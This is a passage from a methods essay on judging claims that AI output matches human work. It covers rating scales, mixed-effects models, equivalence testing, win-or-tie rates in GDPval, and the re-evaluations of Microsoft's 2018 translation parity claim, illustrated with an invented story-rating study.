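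The human-made stories then receive an average rating of 4.13 and the generated ones 4.37. The model appears to lead by 0.24 although its stories are 0.4 less original on average. Because the scale stops at 5, outstanding stories get the same rating as very good ones, while very bad stories are marked down in full.

Liddell and Kruschke recommend an ordered-probit model, which estimates the inner measure and the boundaries between categories from the pattern of scores. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on such models in the statistics program R. The models usually assume that the inner measure follows a bell curve, and a panel of five supplies limited data for checking this.

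Plain averages are less risky than the example might suggest. Averaging can't reverse the order of two sources if both are equally spread out on the inner measure and raters apply the same boundaries to both. The invented study is close to this case, since its means are near the middle of the scale and its spreads are similar. The team should count how often each source received each score, and fit an ordered model if many scores are 1s or 5s or if the two sources' patterns look different.

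Some researchers switch to the median, the middle score, because it needs only the order of the categories. On a five-point scale it discards too much. Consider two sets of 100 scores:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 5 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Second source | 20 | 25 | 35 | 15 | 5 | 2.6 | 3 |

The medians are equal, but the first source has three times as many 5s and a quarter as many 1s, so reporting only the medians could make the sources look equal. The median can also jump by a whole point when a few scores change, if the halfway mark falls near the edge of a category.

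A mean score also doesn't show how much raters disagree. A story that all five raters score 3 has the same average as one that receives 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. The second story divides readers, and an editor might want to read it before the first, which is competent and forgettable. If a model produced mostly the first kind and human writers mostly the second, their averages could match exactly. The sample standard deviation of each story's five scores, which is 0 for the first story and 2 for the second, would show the difference. So would the share of stories that received at least one 5.

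### What to publish

Readers cannot detect these problems from the two averages alone. In the example with a strict and a lenient rater, averages of 2.83 and 3.17 give them no reason to doubt the human lead. They could quickly find its cause if they also had the 60 scores and a code showing which of the two raters gave each one.

ReproHum, a project in which many laboratories try to repeat published human evaluations of language technology, found that papers rarely report this much. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's first search for suitable experiments, which covered five years of papers from a leading conference and its associated journal. Of the 116 papers that seemed practical to repeat, fewer than 5% gave enough public information for anyone to do so. In 59 of the 116, the number of raters was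 unclear.

The team then wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers. They received replies for 39%, and many who replied could no longer find the material, most often because a graduate student had left and nobody had kept the files. Only 20 papers, containing 28 experiments, had enough detail to study closely. None of the 28 had an explicit training session for the raters, and only one included a practice session.

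From these, Belz and colleagues picked six experiments to repeat, but they found errors or design flaws in five. The originals couldn't serve as a fair standard for comparison, so the project decided instead to correct and standardise each experiment, run it in two different laboratories, and compare the two new results with each other.

The sample leaves out authors who didn't reply, and six experiments are too few to reliably estimate how common flaws are. But the flaws do not seem to be limited to those six. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024), which grew out of the same work, recommends preregistration, more careful programming, more pilot testing and public correction of errors after publication.

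*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023) reviewed the repeat experiments that researchers had managed to run and found low reproducibility in both the scores and the conclusions drawn from them. In the second phase of ReproHum, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (*ReproHum #0927-03*) repeated a study in which people had judged the fluency of generated text, and could not reproduce its results. Their raters were more inclined than the original ones to prefer one of the texts.

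Dinkar and colleagues had no access to the original pool of raters or to the individual raters' answers. Those answers would have let them check whether a few unusual raters had produced the original result, or whether the new panel generally differed from the old one. Without them, a failed repetition shows that something differed, but it is hard to tell what.

The Human Evaluation Datasheet is a form meant to prevent this. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) presents its latest version, which researchers fill in online and attach to their paper. They have to describe the works and the raters, and copy in the exact question that raters saw, together with any definition of the criterion. They also record the size of the scale, how they combined the scores, and any rule for excluding raters or single ratings. The previous version had one question about agreement, while the new one has separate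 questions about agreement between raters and each rater's agreement with their own earlier answers. Both are needed to tell random variation in the ratings from differences in taste.

Belz and Thomson want researchers to complete the form before the experiment, as part of a preregistration. The form is long, and they admit that the first one takes real effort. But most papers could report much more than they do. Mei and colleagues looked for 20 pieces of information about each human evaluation, such as the instructions and the raters' pay, and half of the papers gave seven or fewer. Only about half described the instructions.

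Careful researchers also make mistakes. Mei and colleagues include a model paragraph, describing their own study, to show others how to report a study briefly. It gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 on the yes-or-no questions, while their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. The difference hardly matters to their findings, but readers would need the underlying answers to tell which figures are right.

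The invented team could publish nearly everything a reader needs in one spreadsheet with 300 rows, one for each score. Each row would give the story code, the story's source, the rater code, the session, the story's position in that session and the score. Scores from repeat readings would go in extra rows, and another column would mark excluded scores and give the reasons. Anyone could then calculate a rater's source gap, test a different way of averaging or check how the results change without rater E.

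The paper itself would then need only a short results table, with the exact wording of the originality question next to it. The table would list the mean for each source, the standard deviation of the story averages, the number of stories that received each score, the five source gaps, and the reliability of a single rater and of the panel.

In a small panel, replacing raters' names with letters doesn't protect their anonymity if the paper also describes rater D as a fiction editor at a particular magazine, because colleagues could work out who marked down whose story. The team should describe the raters as a group and give only a broad category, such as "editor" or "regular reader", for each code. Before the raters read the first story, the team should ask for their consent to publish their scores.

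## Testing for a difference and for equivalence

In the invented study, generated stories average 3.4 for originality and human-made stories 3.5, a gap of −0.1. A test for a difference checks whether chance could easily produce such a gap if the two sources were equal. A test for equivalence checks whether the true gap is too small to matter. Many claims of parity rest only on a test for a difference that found nothing significant. The invented study also found no significant difference, but it can't show equivalence.

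### Three ways to analyse 300 scores

The simplest analysis treats the 300 scores as unrelated, as if 300 people had each read a different story. The variance of each score is then 1.20, the sum of 0.30 from the story, 0.15 from the rater's severity, 0.05 from the rater's source gap (half of the gap falls on each source, and halving a number quarters its variance) and 0.70 from leftover noise. An average of 150 such scores has a variance of 1.20 / 150 = 0.008, and the difference between two averages has twice that, 0.016. The standard error is therefore 0.126, and the 95% confidence interval extends 0.25 points on either side of the observed gap.

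A t-test, the standard test for comparing two means, gives this answer when run on two columns of 150 scores. The test overstates the evidence because it treats the scores as independent. Rater E's preference for human writing affects 60 of them, but it is evidence about only one person.

The team could instead average the five scores for each story and compare the 30 averages for generated stories with the 30 for human-made ones. Each story then counts once, and the half-width of the confidence interval rises to 0.34. This analysis treats the stories as a sample, but its results apply only to these five raters. Allowing for new raters as well, with the variance formula from the planning stage, raises the half-width to 0.52.

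| Analysis | Half-width | 95% interval for the gap | p-value | Significant results when the sources are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated scores | 0.25 | −0.35 to +0.15 | 0.43 | 35% |
| New stories, same raters | 0.34 | −0.44 to +0.24 | 0.56 | 20% |
| New stories and new raters | 0.52 | −0.62 to +0.42 | 0.70 | 5% |

The last column gives the percentage of teams that would find a difference between two equally good sources if many teams each ran the study with their own stories and raters. A test at the 5% level should find one for 5% of the teams, but a test that treats the scores as independent finds one for about a third.

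The 5% is calculated as if the team knew the variances. The team has to estimate them from only a few raters, and correcting for this widens the interval to between −0.71 and +0.51.

### The mixed-effects model

Researchers usually account for shared stories and raters with a mixed-effects model, which splits each score into its source average, story effect, rater severity, source gap and leftover noise. The model is "mixed" because it has both a fixed effect, the source, and random effects, the stories and raters. Treating the stories and raters as samples lets researchers estimate how much such stories and raters vary in general.

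In lme4, a widely used package for the statistics program R, the whole model fits on one line:

`score ~ source + (1 + source | rater) + (1 | story)`

The `source` term after the tilde represents the gap between the two averages. The bracketed `rater` term gives each rater a severity and a source gap, and `(1 | story)` gives each story its own effect. The software finds the variances that best fit the 300 scores and uses them to calculate the standard error of the gap. In a complete crossed design, the estimated gap stays at −0.1. If a rater drops out halfway, the model also adjusts the gap for the severity of the raters who read each story.

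A common mistake is to write `(1 | rater)`, which lets raters differ in severity but not in the gap they see between sources. Severity cancels out in a crossed design, so the model omits the rater variation that matters, and the half-width falls back to 0.34. A paper should print its model formula, because "we used a mixed-effects model" doesn't rule out this mistake.

The model is also unreliable with very small panels. Suppose the true variance of the source gap across raters is 0.20. With 30 stories per source, the software will estimate this variance as exactly zero in about 6% of studies with five raters and 17% of studies with three, because residual noise can by chance account for all the observed variation between raters. The interval is then too narrow, because it is calculated as if every possible rater had the same source gap. Some researchers respond by deleting the variance term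 from the model, which leaves the interval too narrow and hides the problem from readers.

The invented scores have a milder version of this problem. The five source gaps have an observed variance of 0.10, but noise explains nearly half of it, so the fitted model would estimate the underlying variance at about 0.05 and give a half-width of about 0.4. The team should report that half-width alongside the 0.52 that follows from the more cautious value of 0.20 used in planning. Both intervals are much too wide to settle the question.

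### Resampling the stories and the raters

The bootstrap gives a similar interval without a formula. The team draws 30 generated stories at random from its 30, with repeats allowed, and does the same with the human-made stories. It then draws five raters in the same way. One draw might contain rater A three times and raters B and D once each. On the full set of stories, those raters would give a gap of +0.14. The team calculates the gap for the drawn raters on the drawn stories and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of these gaps.

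A bootstrap that resamples stories but keeps the five raters fixed leaves out the variation between raters, just as averaging by story does. Resampling the raters too only partly fixes this, because with five raters the bootstrap understates the variation between them by about a fifth. It also counts some of the residual noise more than once, which widens the interval. A mixed model is the better main analysis for a small panel, and the bootstrap is a useful check on it.

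### Checking the dependence on single raters

Many studies have too few raters to estimate the variation between them, but they can still check whether one rater is responsible for the result. Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) do this carefully in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*. They gave GPT-5 a set of 19 written rules for hearing consultations and had it interview simulated patients played by another AI model. Seventeen practising audiologists interviewed the same simulated patients by text. Four audiologists, some of whom had also conducted consultations, scored the transcripts without knowing the source, and nobody scored their own.

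Over 58 cases, the AI averaged 4.30 and the humans 2.96 on a five-point scale. The difference, calculated before rounding the averages, was +1.35, with a 95% interval from +1.15 to +1.54. A bootstrap gave +1.16 to +1.53. Both methods treat the cases as a sample and the four raters as fixed, so the intervals describe how the result might change with new cases but the same raters.

Only two of the four raters scored each consultation, so a harsh or enthusiastic rater could have had a large influence. Li and colleagues therefore calculated the gap separately for each rater, then repeated the analysis leaving out each rater in turn. All four raters favoured the AI, by 0.64 to 2.34 points, and the overall gap stayed between +1.10 and +1.60 whichever rater was left out. In the invented study, the gap ranges from −0.20 to 0.00 when one rater is left out, so removing a single person can eliminate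 it.

The check supports the direction of the result better than its size. The four raters' source gaps range from 0.64 to 2.34, so their standard deviation is at least 0.69. For a conclusion about audiologists in general, the interval would extend at least 1.1 points on either side of the average, from roughly +0.2 to +2.5 or wider. Part of the spread comes from the cases, since the rater with the largest gap scored only Chinese-language consultations. Without that rater, the AI's lead on the Chinese cases fell from 1.75 to about 1.3. The researchers say they can't tell whether the rater was unusually severe or, as a native speaker, more sensitive to differences.

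Seventeen audiologists produced the 58 human consultations, so several transcripts reflect the habits of the same person, but the paired test treats them as unrelated. A mixed model would include the audiologist as a random effect, alongside the case and the rater. In that model, a lead of 1.35 could probably still be statistically significant, but a lead of 0.1 would not.

The researchers had developed the system's 19 rules using the same 21-item rubric that the raters applied, whereas the human audiologists never saw the rubric. Statistics can't remove this limitation, and the researchers acknowledge that blinding does not solve it.

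### What a large p-value leaves open

A non-significant result does not establish parity, because a weak study will often miss a real difference, and collecting less data makes that more likely.

In *AI-Generated Slides*, Leinonen, Zhang and Hellas (2026) studied lecture slides for a university web programming course. AI coding assistants turned chapters of the instructor's online textbook into slides for ten lecture segments, and the instructor made the slides for twelve others. Students knew that some slides might be AI-generated, but not which. After each segment they rated the slides from 1 to 7 and guessed who had made them.

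The 199 ratings of AI slides and the 260 ratings of the instructor's slides both averaged 5.1. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the ratings instead of their averages, gave p = 0.84. The researchers correctly wrote that they had failed to find evidence of a difference, but they then concluded that the two kinds of slides were similar in quality, which the p-value can't show.

According to a footnote in the paper, the ratings also violate the test's assumption of independence, because the same students rated many segments. The segments are a second source of dependence, since 12 to 28 students rated each one. Treating all 459 ratings as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of about ±0.18. Treating each segment as one work and comparing the paper's segment averages gives about ±0.3.

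So the conclusion may well be right. If the researchers had decided in advance that differences of less than half a point on the seven-point scale did not matter, their data would probably have shown equivalence. That result would apply only to one instructor's slides and AI slides that the same instructor had corrected, cut and restyled, with the same person lecturing from both.

The study's other claim, that students could not reliably tell the source, is weaker because it rests on p = 0.1. The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen rating of an AI slide was higher on the "made by AI" scale than one of a human slide about 54% of the time, counting ties as half. That is close to guessing, but the p-value alone would not rule out that students could tell somewhat better than this.

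### Two one-sided tests

To show equivalence, researchers first choose an equivalence margin, below which they treat a difference as too small to matter. If the invented team chooses 0.3 points, it must then reject two hypotheses, that the model is behind by 0.3 or more and that it is ahead by 0.3 or more. This method is called two one-sided tests (TOST). Unlike the usual test, it starts from the assumption that the sources differ by at least the margin.

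The observed gap of −0.1 is 0.2 above the lower bound of −0.3, or 0.76 standard errors (SE = 0.263), which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.22. It is 0.4 below the upper bound of +0.3, or 1.52 standard errors, which gives p = 0.06. Equivalence requires both p-values to be 0.05 or less. Both are larger, so the test does not show equivalence.

An equivalent and simpler procedure is to calculate a 90% interval and check whether all of it lies between −0.3 and +0.3. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has a 5% error rate and uses one end of the interval. The risk of falsely claiming equivalence stays at 5%, since the true gap can't be both below −0.3 and above +0.3. For the invented study, the 90% interval runs from −0.53 to +0.33, which extends past the margin at both ends.

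The tests for a difference and for equivalence can give any combination of answers, as these invented results show:

| Observed gap | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.26 | −0.62 to +0.42 | −0.53 to +0.33 | No | No |
| −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.25 to +0.15 | −0.21 to +0.11 | No | Yes |
| −0.15 | 0.07 | −0.29 to −0.01 | −0.27 to −0.03 | Yes | Yes |
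| −0.60 | 0.10 | −0.80 to −0.40 | −0.76 to −0.44 | Yes | No |

The top row is the invented study, and its result is inconclusive. The two results in the third row are compatible, because a large study can establish both that the human writers are ahead and that their lead is too small to matter.

Ignoring the shared stories and raters is as serious an error in an equivalence test as in a test for a difference. Treating the 300 scores as unrelated gives a 90% interval from −0.31 to +0.11, which extends just beyond the margin of 0.3. With a margin of a third of a point, the team would have declared equivalence. If the true gap were exactly 0.3, researchers using this analysis would declare the sources equivalent within 0.3 in about 15% of studies instead of 5%.

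### Planning for equivalence

The invented study could never have shown equivalence within 0.3. Its 90% interval is 0.43 wide on each side, so it would not have fitted inside the margin even if the two averages had been identical. The team could have worked this out before recruiting anyone. The chances for larger studies, with the same variances, are:

| Raters | Works per source | Half-width of 90% interval | Chance of showing equivalence if the true gap is 0 | If the true gap is 0.1 |
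|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 0.43 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 60 | 0.30 | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 60 | 0.24 | 32% | 26% |
| 30 | 90 | 0.19 | 63% | 48% |
| 40 | 120 | 0.17 | 81% | 62% |

A study needs about 40 raters and 120 stories per source to have the usual 80% chance of showing equivalence, assuming the model and the human writers are exactly equal. If each rater reads only 60 of the 240 stories, the chance falls to 77%, but the reading becomes manageable.

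Assuming a true gap of zero is optimistic. If the true gap is 0.1, which few people would call important, the same study fails to show equivalence nearly four times in ten. A team that expects a small gap should plan for it or be prepared to publish an inconclusive result.

### Justifying the margin

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, which no formula can supply. The margin should come from the decision that the study is meant to inform. If a magazine editor would choose the cheaper source as long as its mean originality rating was no more than 0.3 points lower, the team has a reason to set the margin at 0.3. The mean would fall by that much if the whole panel rated nine of the 30 generated stories a full point lower.

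The margin of 0.3 is more than half the standard deviation of true originality among stories from one source, which is about 0.55. If the model were behind by the full 0.3, its average story would be less original than about 71% of the human-made ones. Some readers would not accept that as parity. Halving the margin to 0.15 would meet their objection but require about four times as many raters and works, or 160 raters and 480 works per source.

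Differences between groups of people can suggest an equivalence margin, but it is often far too wide. In the chess study, the two sets of human-made puzzles differed by 0.69 in creativity on a scale from 0 to 3, and with a margin that wide, the generated puzzles would have counted as equivalent to almost any other set.

Drug trials offer a better way to choose the margin. When researchers test whether a new drug works as well as an established one, they make the margin smaller than the established drug's advantage over a placebo, because otherwise a useless drug could pass. The invented team could include a source that everyone expects to be worse, such as stories by an old model. If those stories scored 0.5 below the human ones, a margin of 0.3 would let a new model pass while trailing the human stories by more than half that much. The old model's stories would also show whether the panel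 can detect a known difference. If the panel rated them level with the human stories, the same rating for the new model would be poor evidence that it matched the human writers. The team should include only a few weak stories, since poor works can make the better ones look alike.

Standard labels such as "a small effect is 0.2 standard deviations" are a poor basis for choosing a margin. They don't refer to stories, editors or readers, and the standard deviation changes with the panel. Noisier raters increase it, so a margin defined this way widens as the measurements get worse.

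The team has to fix the equivalence margin before it sees the scores, because afterwards it can always find a margin wide enough to show equivalence. In the invented study, a margin of 0.54 would be wide enough, and an author who wanted that result could find reasons for choosing about half a point.

In the audiology study, the AI did better by 3 percentage points on one of the 21 items, whether the consultation was free of invented information. The 95% interval ran from 5 points worse to 10 points better, and Li and colleagues warn that this "should not be interpreted as equivalence". The 90% interval would run from about −3 to +9 points, which would fit inside a margin of 10 points but not one of 5. The researchers had set neither margin, and they were right not to choose one after seeing the results.

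### Non-inferiority

A team often doesn't mind if its model is better than people. A publisher deciding whether to use generated stories, for example, needs to know only that they aren't much worse than human-written ones. In that case the team can run a non-inferiority test, which keeps only the lower half of the equivalence test. The null hypothesis is that the model is behind by 0.3 or more, and rejecting it puts no limit on how far ahead the model might be.

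Testing for non-inferiority requires less data than testing for equivalence. Thirty raters and 90 works per source give an 82% chance of showing non-inferiority when the true gap is zero, compared with 63% for equivalence. The number of scores in a fully crossed design drops from 9,600 to 5,400. The invented study still fails to show non-inferiority, because its 90% interval goes down to −0.53.

The wording of the claim has to match the test. A non-inferiority test can establish that the generated work is "not worse than the freelancers by more than 0.3 points". "On par" is a stronger claim, because it suggests that neither side is ahead. A team also has to choose the direction of the test before seeing the results. If it decides to test for non-inferiority only after seeing the human writers slightly ahead, it has picked the easier test because of the result.

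### Win-or-tie rates

Side-by-side comparisons usually measure how often each source wins, and how ties are counted can make a weaker source look equal. The best-known example is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built from real professional work. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks and the documents, spreadsheets, slides or other files they had produced for them. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time, and the paper describes the leading models as approaching industry experts.

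If a model and a professional are equally good, each scores 50% plus half of the tie rate on "win or tie". For example, if graders prefer each one 40% of the time and call the remaining 20% ties, both score 60%. A score of 47.6% is therefore near parity only if ties are rare.

If 20% of the comparisons with Claude Opus 4.1 were ties, the model would have won 27.6% and lost 52.4%, nearly twice as many losses as wins. Counting each tie as half a win, it would score 37.6%, where 50% means equality. Researchers can avoid the confusion by reporting wins, ties and losses separately. A sign test, which some translation studies use, drops the ties and tests whether wins and losses are equally common.

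Testing for equivalence requires a margin here too, even if the team drops ties. Suppose a study of 30 pairs has 12 wins, 6 ties and 12 losses for the model. The difference between the win rate and the loss rate is zero, but its 95% interval extends 32 percentage points in each direction. A team would need about 690 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that two equal sources differ by less than 10 points, even if every pair had its own works and its own judge.

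GDPval collected 1,980 comparisons for each model on only 220 tasks, because the model answered each task three times and three experts graded each answer. The margin of error around 47.6% lies between about 2 points, the value if all the comparisons were independent, and almost 7 points, the value if the nine verdicts on each task always agreed.

The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner. With the 40–20–40 split above, two graders who answered at random in those proportions would agree 52% of the time, so 71% is about 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For a weak model that wins 12% of comparisons and ties 8%, chance agreement would be 73%, which may be one reason agreement was highest for the less capable models. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate tasks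 that GPT-5 had lost, those experts preferred the model's work in 23% of the new ratings.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tie rate matters less for a score as high as GPT-5.5's, because a model that won and lost equally often would reach 84.9% only if about 70% of the comparisons were ties. Unless ties were that common, GPT-5.5 beat the professionals more often than it lost to them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a tie rate of about 35% would explain the score without any advantage over the professionals. The table gives only the combined rates, so readers can't check how common ties were.

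Who does the grading also matters. GDPval's automatic grader, which used GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time and did worse on the output of strong OpenAI models.

More recent announcements have moved away from the measure. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in July, include no win-or-tie rate. They use Elo ratings, which convert head-to-head results into points, for a variant called GDPval-AA. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 1,748 and Claude Fable 5 about 1,760. Such ratings can rank models, but on their own they don't show how often any model matches a professional. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GDPval-AA from its main index of model ability.

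## When a finding of parity changed with the design

Researchers seldom change the design of a published parity study piece by piece to see whether the result still holds. The best-documented exception is in machine translation. In 2018 a team at Microsoft reported that its system had matched professional translators, and released the translations and ratings. Other researchers then re-evaluated the same translations using different study designs.

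### The parity claim of 2018

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, used a test set of 2,001 sentences from WMT, an annual conference that runs a competition between translation systems. They ordered new professional translations of all of them because they had found some existing ones very poor. Bilingual crowd workers then saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation at a time and used a slider to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning.

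| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| New professional translation | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output, corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Best system in the 2017 competition | 62.3 |
| Human translation that came with the test set | 62.1 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of the machine and human translations, and their system met that definition. If they had kept the human translation that came with the test set, they would have reported that the machine led by almost seven points.

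Parity under this definition is easier to reach in a smaller study, as the Microsoft data show. The team ran the same comparison three times on the same sentences, with at least 609 scores per translation each time. In two of the three rounds, the corrected Google output was statistically indistinguishable from the new professional translation, so it too had reached parity by this definition. When the team pooled the three rounds, the difference became significant and the corrected output ranked in a lower group.

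The study was careful in other ways. Hassan and colleagues repeated it on three more samples of sentences and hid deliberately damaged translations among the real ones to catch inattentive workers. They also warned that parity on one test set does not automatically extend to other languages or subjects.

### Changing the sentences and the raters

Half of the Chinese sentences in the test set were originally English. The WMT organisers had translated them into Chinese so the test set could be used in both directions. On that half, the Microsoft system was therefore translating text back into its original language. Translated text tends to be simpler than text written from scratch. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared equal amounts of both kinds and found that the sentences originally written in Chinese had a 13% higher ratio of different words to total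 words.

They then reanalysed Microsoft's own crowd-worker ratings with a mixed-effects model that treated both sentences and raters as samples. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation led by about 5 points out of 100. The p-value was 0.06 in the full model and below 0.05 in a model of those sentences alone. On the other half of the test, which was first written in English and was easier for a machine, the machine was slightly ahead, though not significantly. I find this the most convincing of the criticisms because it needed no new raters.

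Toral and colleagues also had new raters, two professional translators and three Chinese-speaking researchers in language technology, rank three translations of each sentence: a professional human translation, Microsoft's and Google's. The researchers resembled the people who often judge translations at WMT. On sentences first written in Chinese, the professional translators put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's on TrueSkill, a scale that turns head-to-head results into ratings. The researchers put it only 0.38 points ahead, which was not significant.

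The professionals also agreed with each other more closely, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13 for the other group, though 0.25 is still low. With only two people in one group and three in the other, the difference between the groups could partly reflect the individuals rather than their professions. It does fit the pattern among readers of fiction, where trained writers judged prompted models more harshly than general readers did.

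### Sentences and whole articles

Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, while a human translator reads the whole article. The crowd workers saw single sentences in random order, so they could not notice mistakes that only show up across sentences.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether this mattered. They showed professional translators, who had 13.7 years of experience on average, the human translation and the Microsoft translation together, without saying which was which. The translators chose the better one or called a tie. Each judged some isolated sentences and some complete news articles, all originally written in Chinese. Four judged adequacy, or how well the English conveys the Chinese. Four others judged which text was better English, without seeing the Chinese.

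| Criterion | What the translators saw | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy | Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

On adequacy, raters favored the machine by 8 percentage points when they judged single sentences, but favored the human translation by 15 points when they judged whole articles. Only the human lead was statistically significant. One article, about an app, shows how this can happen. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences. A rater who sees only one of those sentences may accept the name, because the inconsistency is visible only across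 sentences.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had replaced crowd workers with professionals and scores with choices, and either change could have produced a different verdict. But when the professionals judged sentences, they still found no significant difference in adequacy, just as the crowd workers had. The verdict changed only when they judged articles, so context is the likely cause.

Showing that two conditions differ takes a test of the difference between them, not just a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other. Leaving out ties, the translators preferred the human version in 86 of 189 choices between sentences and 104 of 178 choices between articles. If all the choices were independent, a shift that large would have a p-value of about 0.01. But only four translators made the choices, and two judged each text, so the choices weren't independent and the evidence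 for a shift is weaker than that. Kappa between these raters ranged from 0.13 to 0.32.

The result for single sentences doesn't show parity either. Even under the generous assumption of independence, its 95% interval runs from a machine lead of about 21 points to a human lead of about 5.

### A different human translator

Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, brought these experiments together and added one. They bought a second professional translation from another agency, which had it edited by a native English speaker. Professional translators then compared it with the first human translation and with the machine's, again on whole articles:

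| Adequacy, whole articles | Preferred the former | Tie | Preferred the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human translation against the machine | 52.0% | 11.0% | 37.0% |
| Second human translation against the machine | 50.0% | 9.0% | 41.0% |
| First human translation against the second | 64.0% | 9.0% | 27.0% |

The widest gap is between the two professionals. The second translation's lead over the machine in adequacy was not statistically significant, so if Microsoft had hired the other agency, even a study with expert raters and full articles could have led to a claim of parity on that measure. On fluency, the second translation beat the machine by 61% to 18%.

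An error count suggests why. One of the researchers, a native speaker of both languages, marked errors in 150 sentences from each version without knowing which version each came from. The first translator's version had errors in 81 sentences, the second's in 103 and the machine's in 118. But the second translator had left out part of the meaning in 62 sentences, and the machine in only 34. The editing had probably made the English smoother by dropping details.

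The critics' own studies were small and narrow. They used four translators for each criterion, two professionals for the comparison of raters and one person to count errors, all on news translated from Chinese into English, as Läubli and colleagues acknowledge. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the experiment on sentences and articles assumed that professional translation was still better and set out to find which design revealed that. A design that produces a wider gap is more sensitive only if the gap is real. If it isn't, the design may favour human translators.

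The error count helps here because it doesn't rely on anyone's overall preference. Evidence from outside the group also supports the critics. In 2019, WMT gave raters more context and stopped using source texts that were themselves translations. An English-to-Czech system that had outscored the human translation in 2018 now scored significantly worse than the human one.

### Translation in 2026

The critics of 2018 showed that the evidence for parity was weak, but left open whether machines would catch up. Machine translations have since surpassed many professional ones under the kind of design the critics recommended.

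Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe a competition with professional annotators, source texts in their original language and whole documents. The organisers picked some of the texts because a program predicted they would be hard to translate. Human translations finished in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, equalled or beat the human translation in ten.

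The results differ greatly between languages. These are average scores out of 100 for six of the pairs:

| Languages | Human translation | Best system | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 40 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 39 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 1 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 4 |

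The human and machine translations into Maasai were both close to useless, although the small gap between them makes Maasai look like the best case of parity. The systems often wrote in Swahili instead, and the low score of the human version suggests that something went wrong there too. Parity with people means little unless the people did the job well, and a report can show that only by giving the scores themselves.

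A single annotator judged all of the translations from Czech to German, so the machine's lead of almost eight points in the table may reflect that person's taste. The literary texts from English were two chapters of one amateur story from a fan fiction website. They received the highest scores of any kind of text, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect this is partly because annotators who mark errors reward translations that are correct but flat. They also note that the human translators, though professionals, revised their work less thoroughly than they would for a published book or a sworn document.

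*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) looked at earlier WMT competitions in which experts had marked every error. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. Its best placing in 2024 was second, for Japanese to Chinese, and a year later it came first for that pair. The texts, translators, annotators and systems had all changed, so we can't tell which change moved the human translation from second place to first.

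Today's strongest systems are newer than any in these comparisons, and their developers increasingly use AI judges. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) ranks several dozen current systems by scores from other models and includes no human translator in the ranking. The team explains that strong models now score so similarly on standard tests that the usual automatic measures struggle to separate them.

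Human raters also struggle to judge translations. Ten annotators with degrees in English each scored 651 translations from 0 to 100, and for a typical translation their scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points. They also compared three translations of each text, and on average their choice between two translations matched that of an expert panel only 54.7% of the time. If an ordinary panel finds no difference between two current translations, the result may therefore reflect the panel's limits more than the quality of the translations.

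In its plan for the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) also said that many language pairs would have no human translation to compare systems against, and that it would encourage translators working on the other pairs to start from a machine's output and correct it. Hassan and colleagues had treated corrected machine output as a separate category, and their crowd workers rated it below translation from scratch. A future claim that a system matches "human translation" may therefore mean that it matches another system's output corrected by a person.

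Machines now equal or beat ordinary professional translators for many pairs of widely used languages, and the best evidence for this comes from studies stricter than Microsoft's. Professionals were still ahead in 2025 for Icelandic, Estonian and some other languages.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

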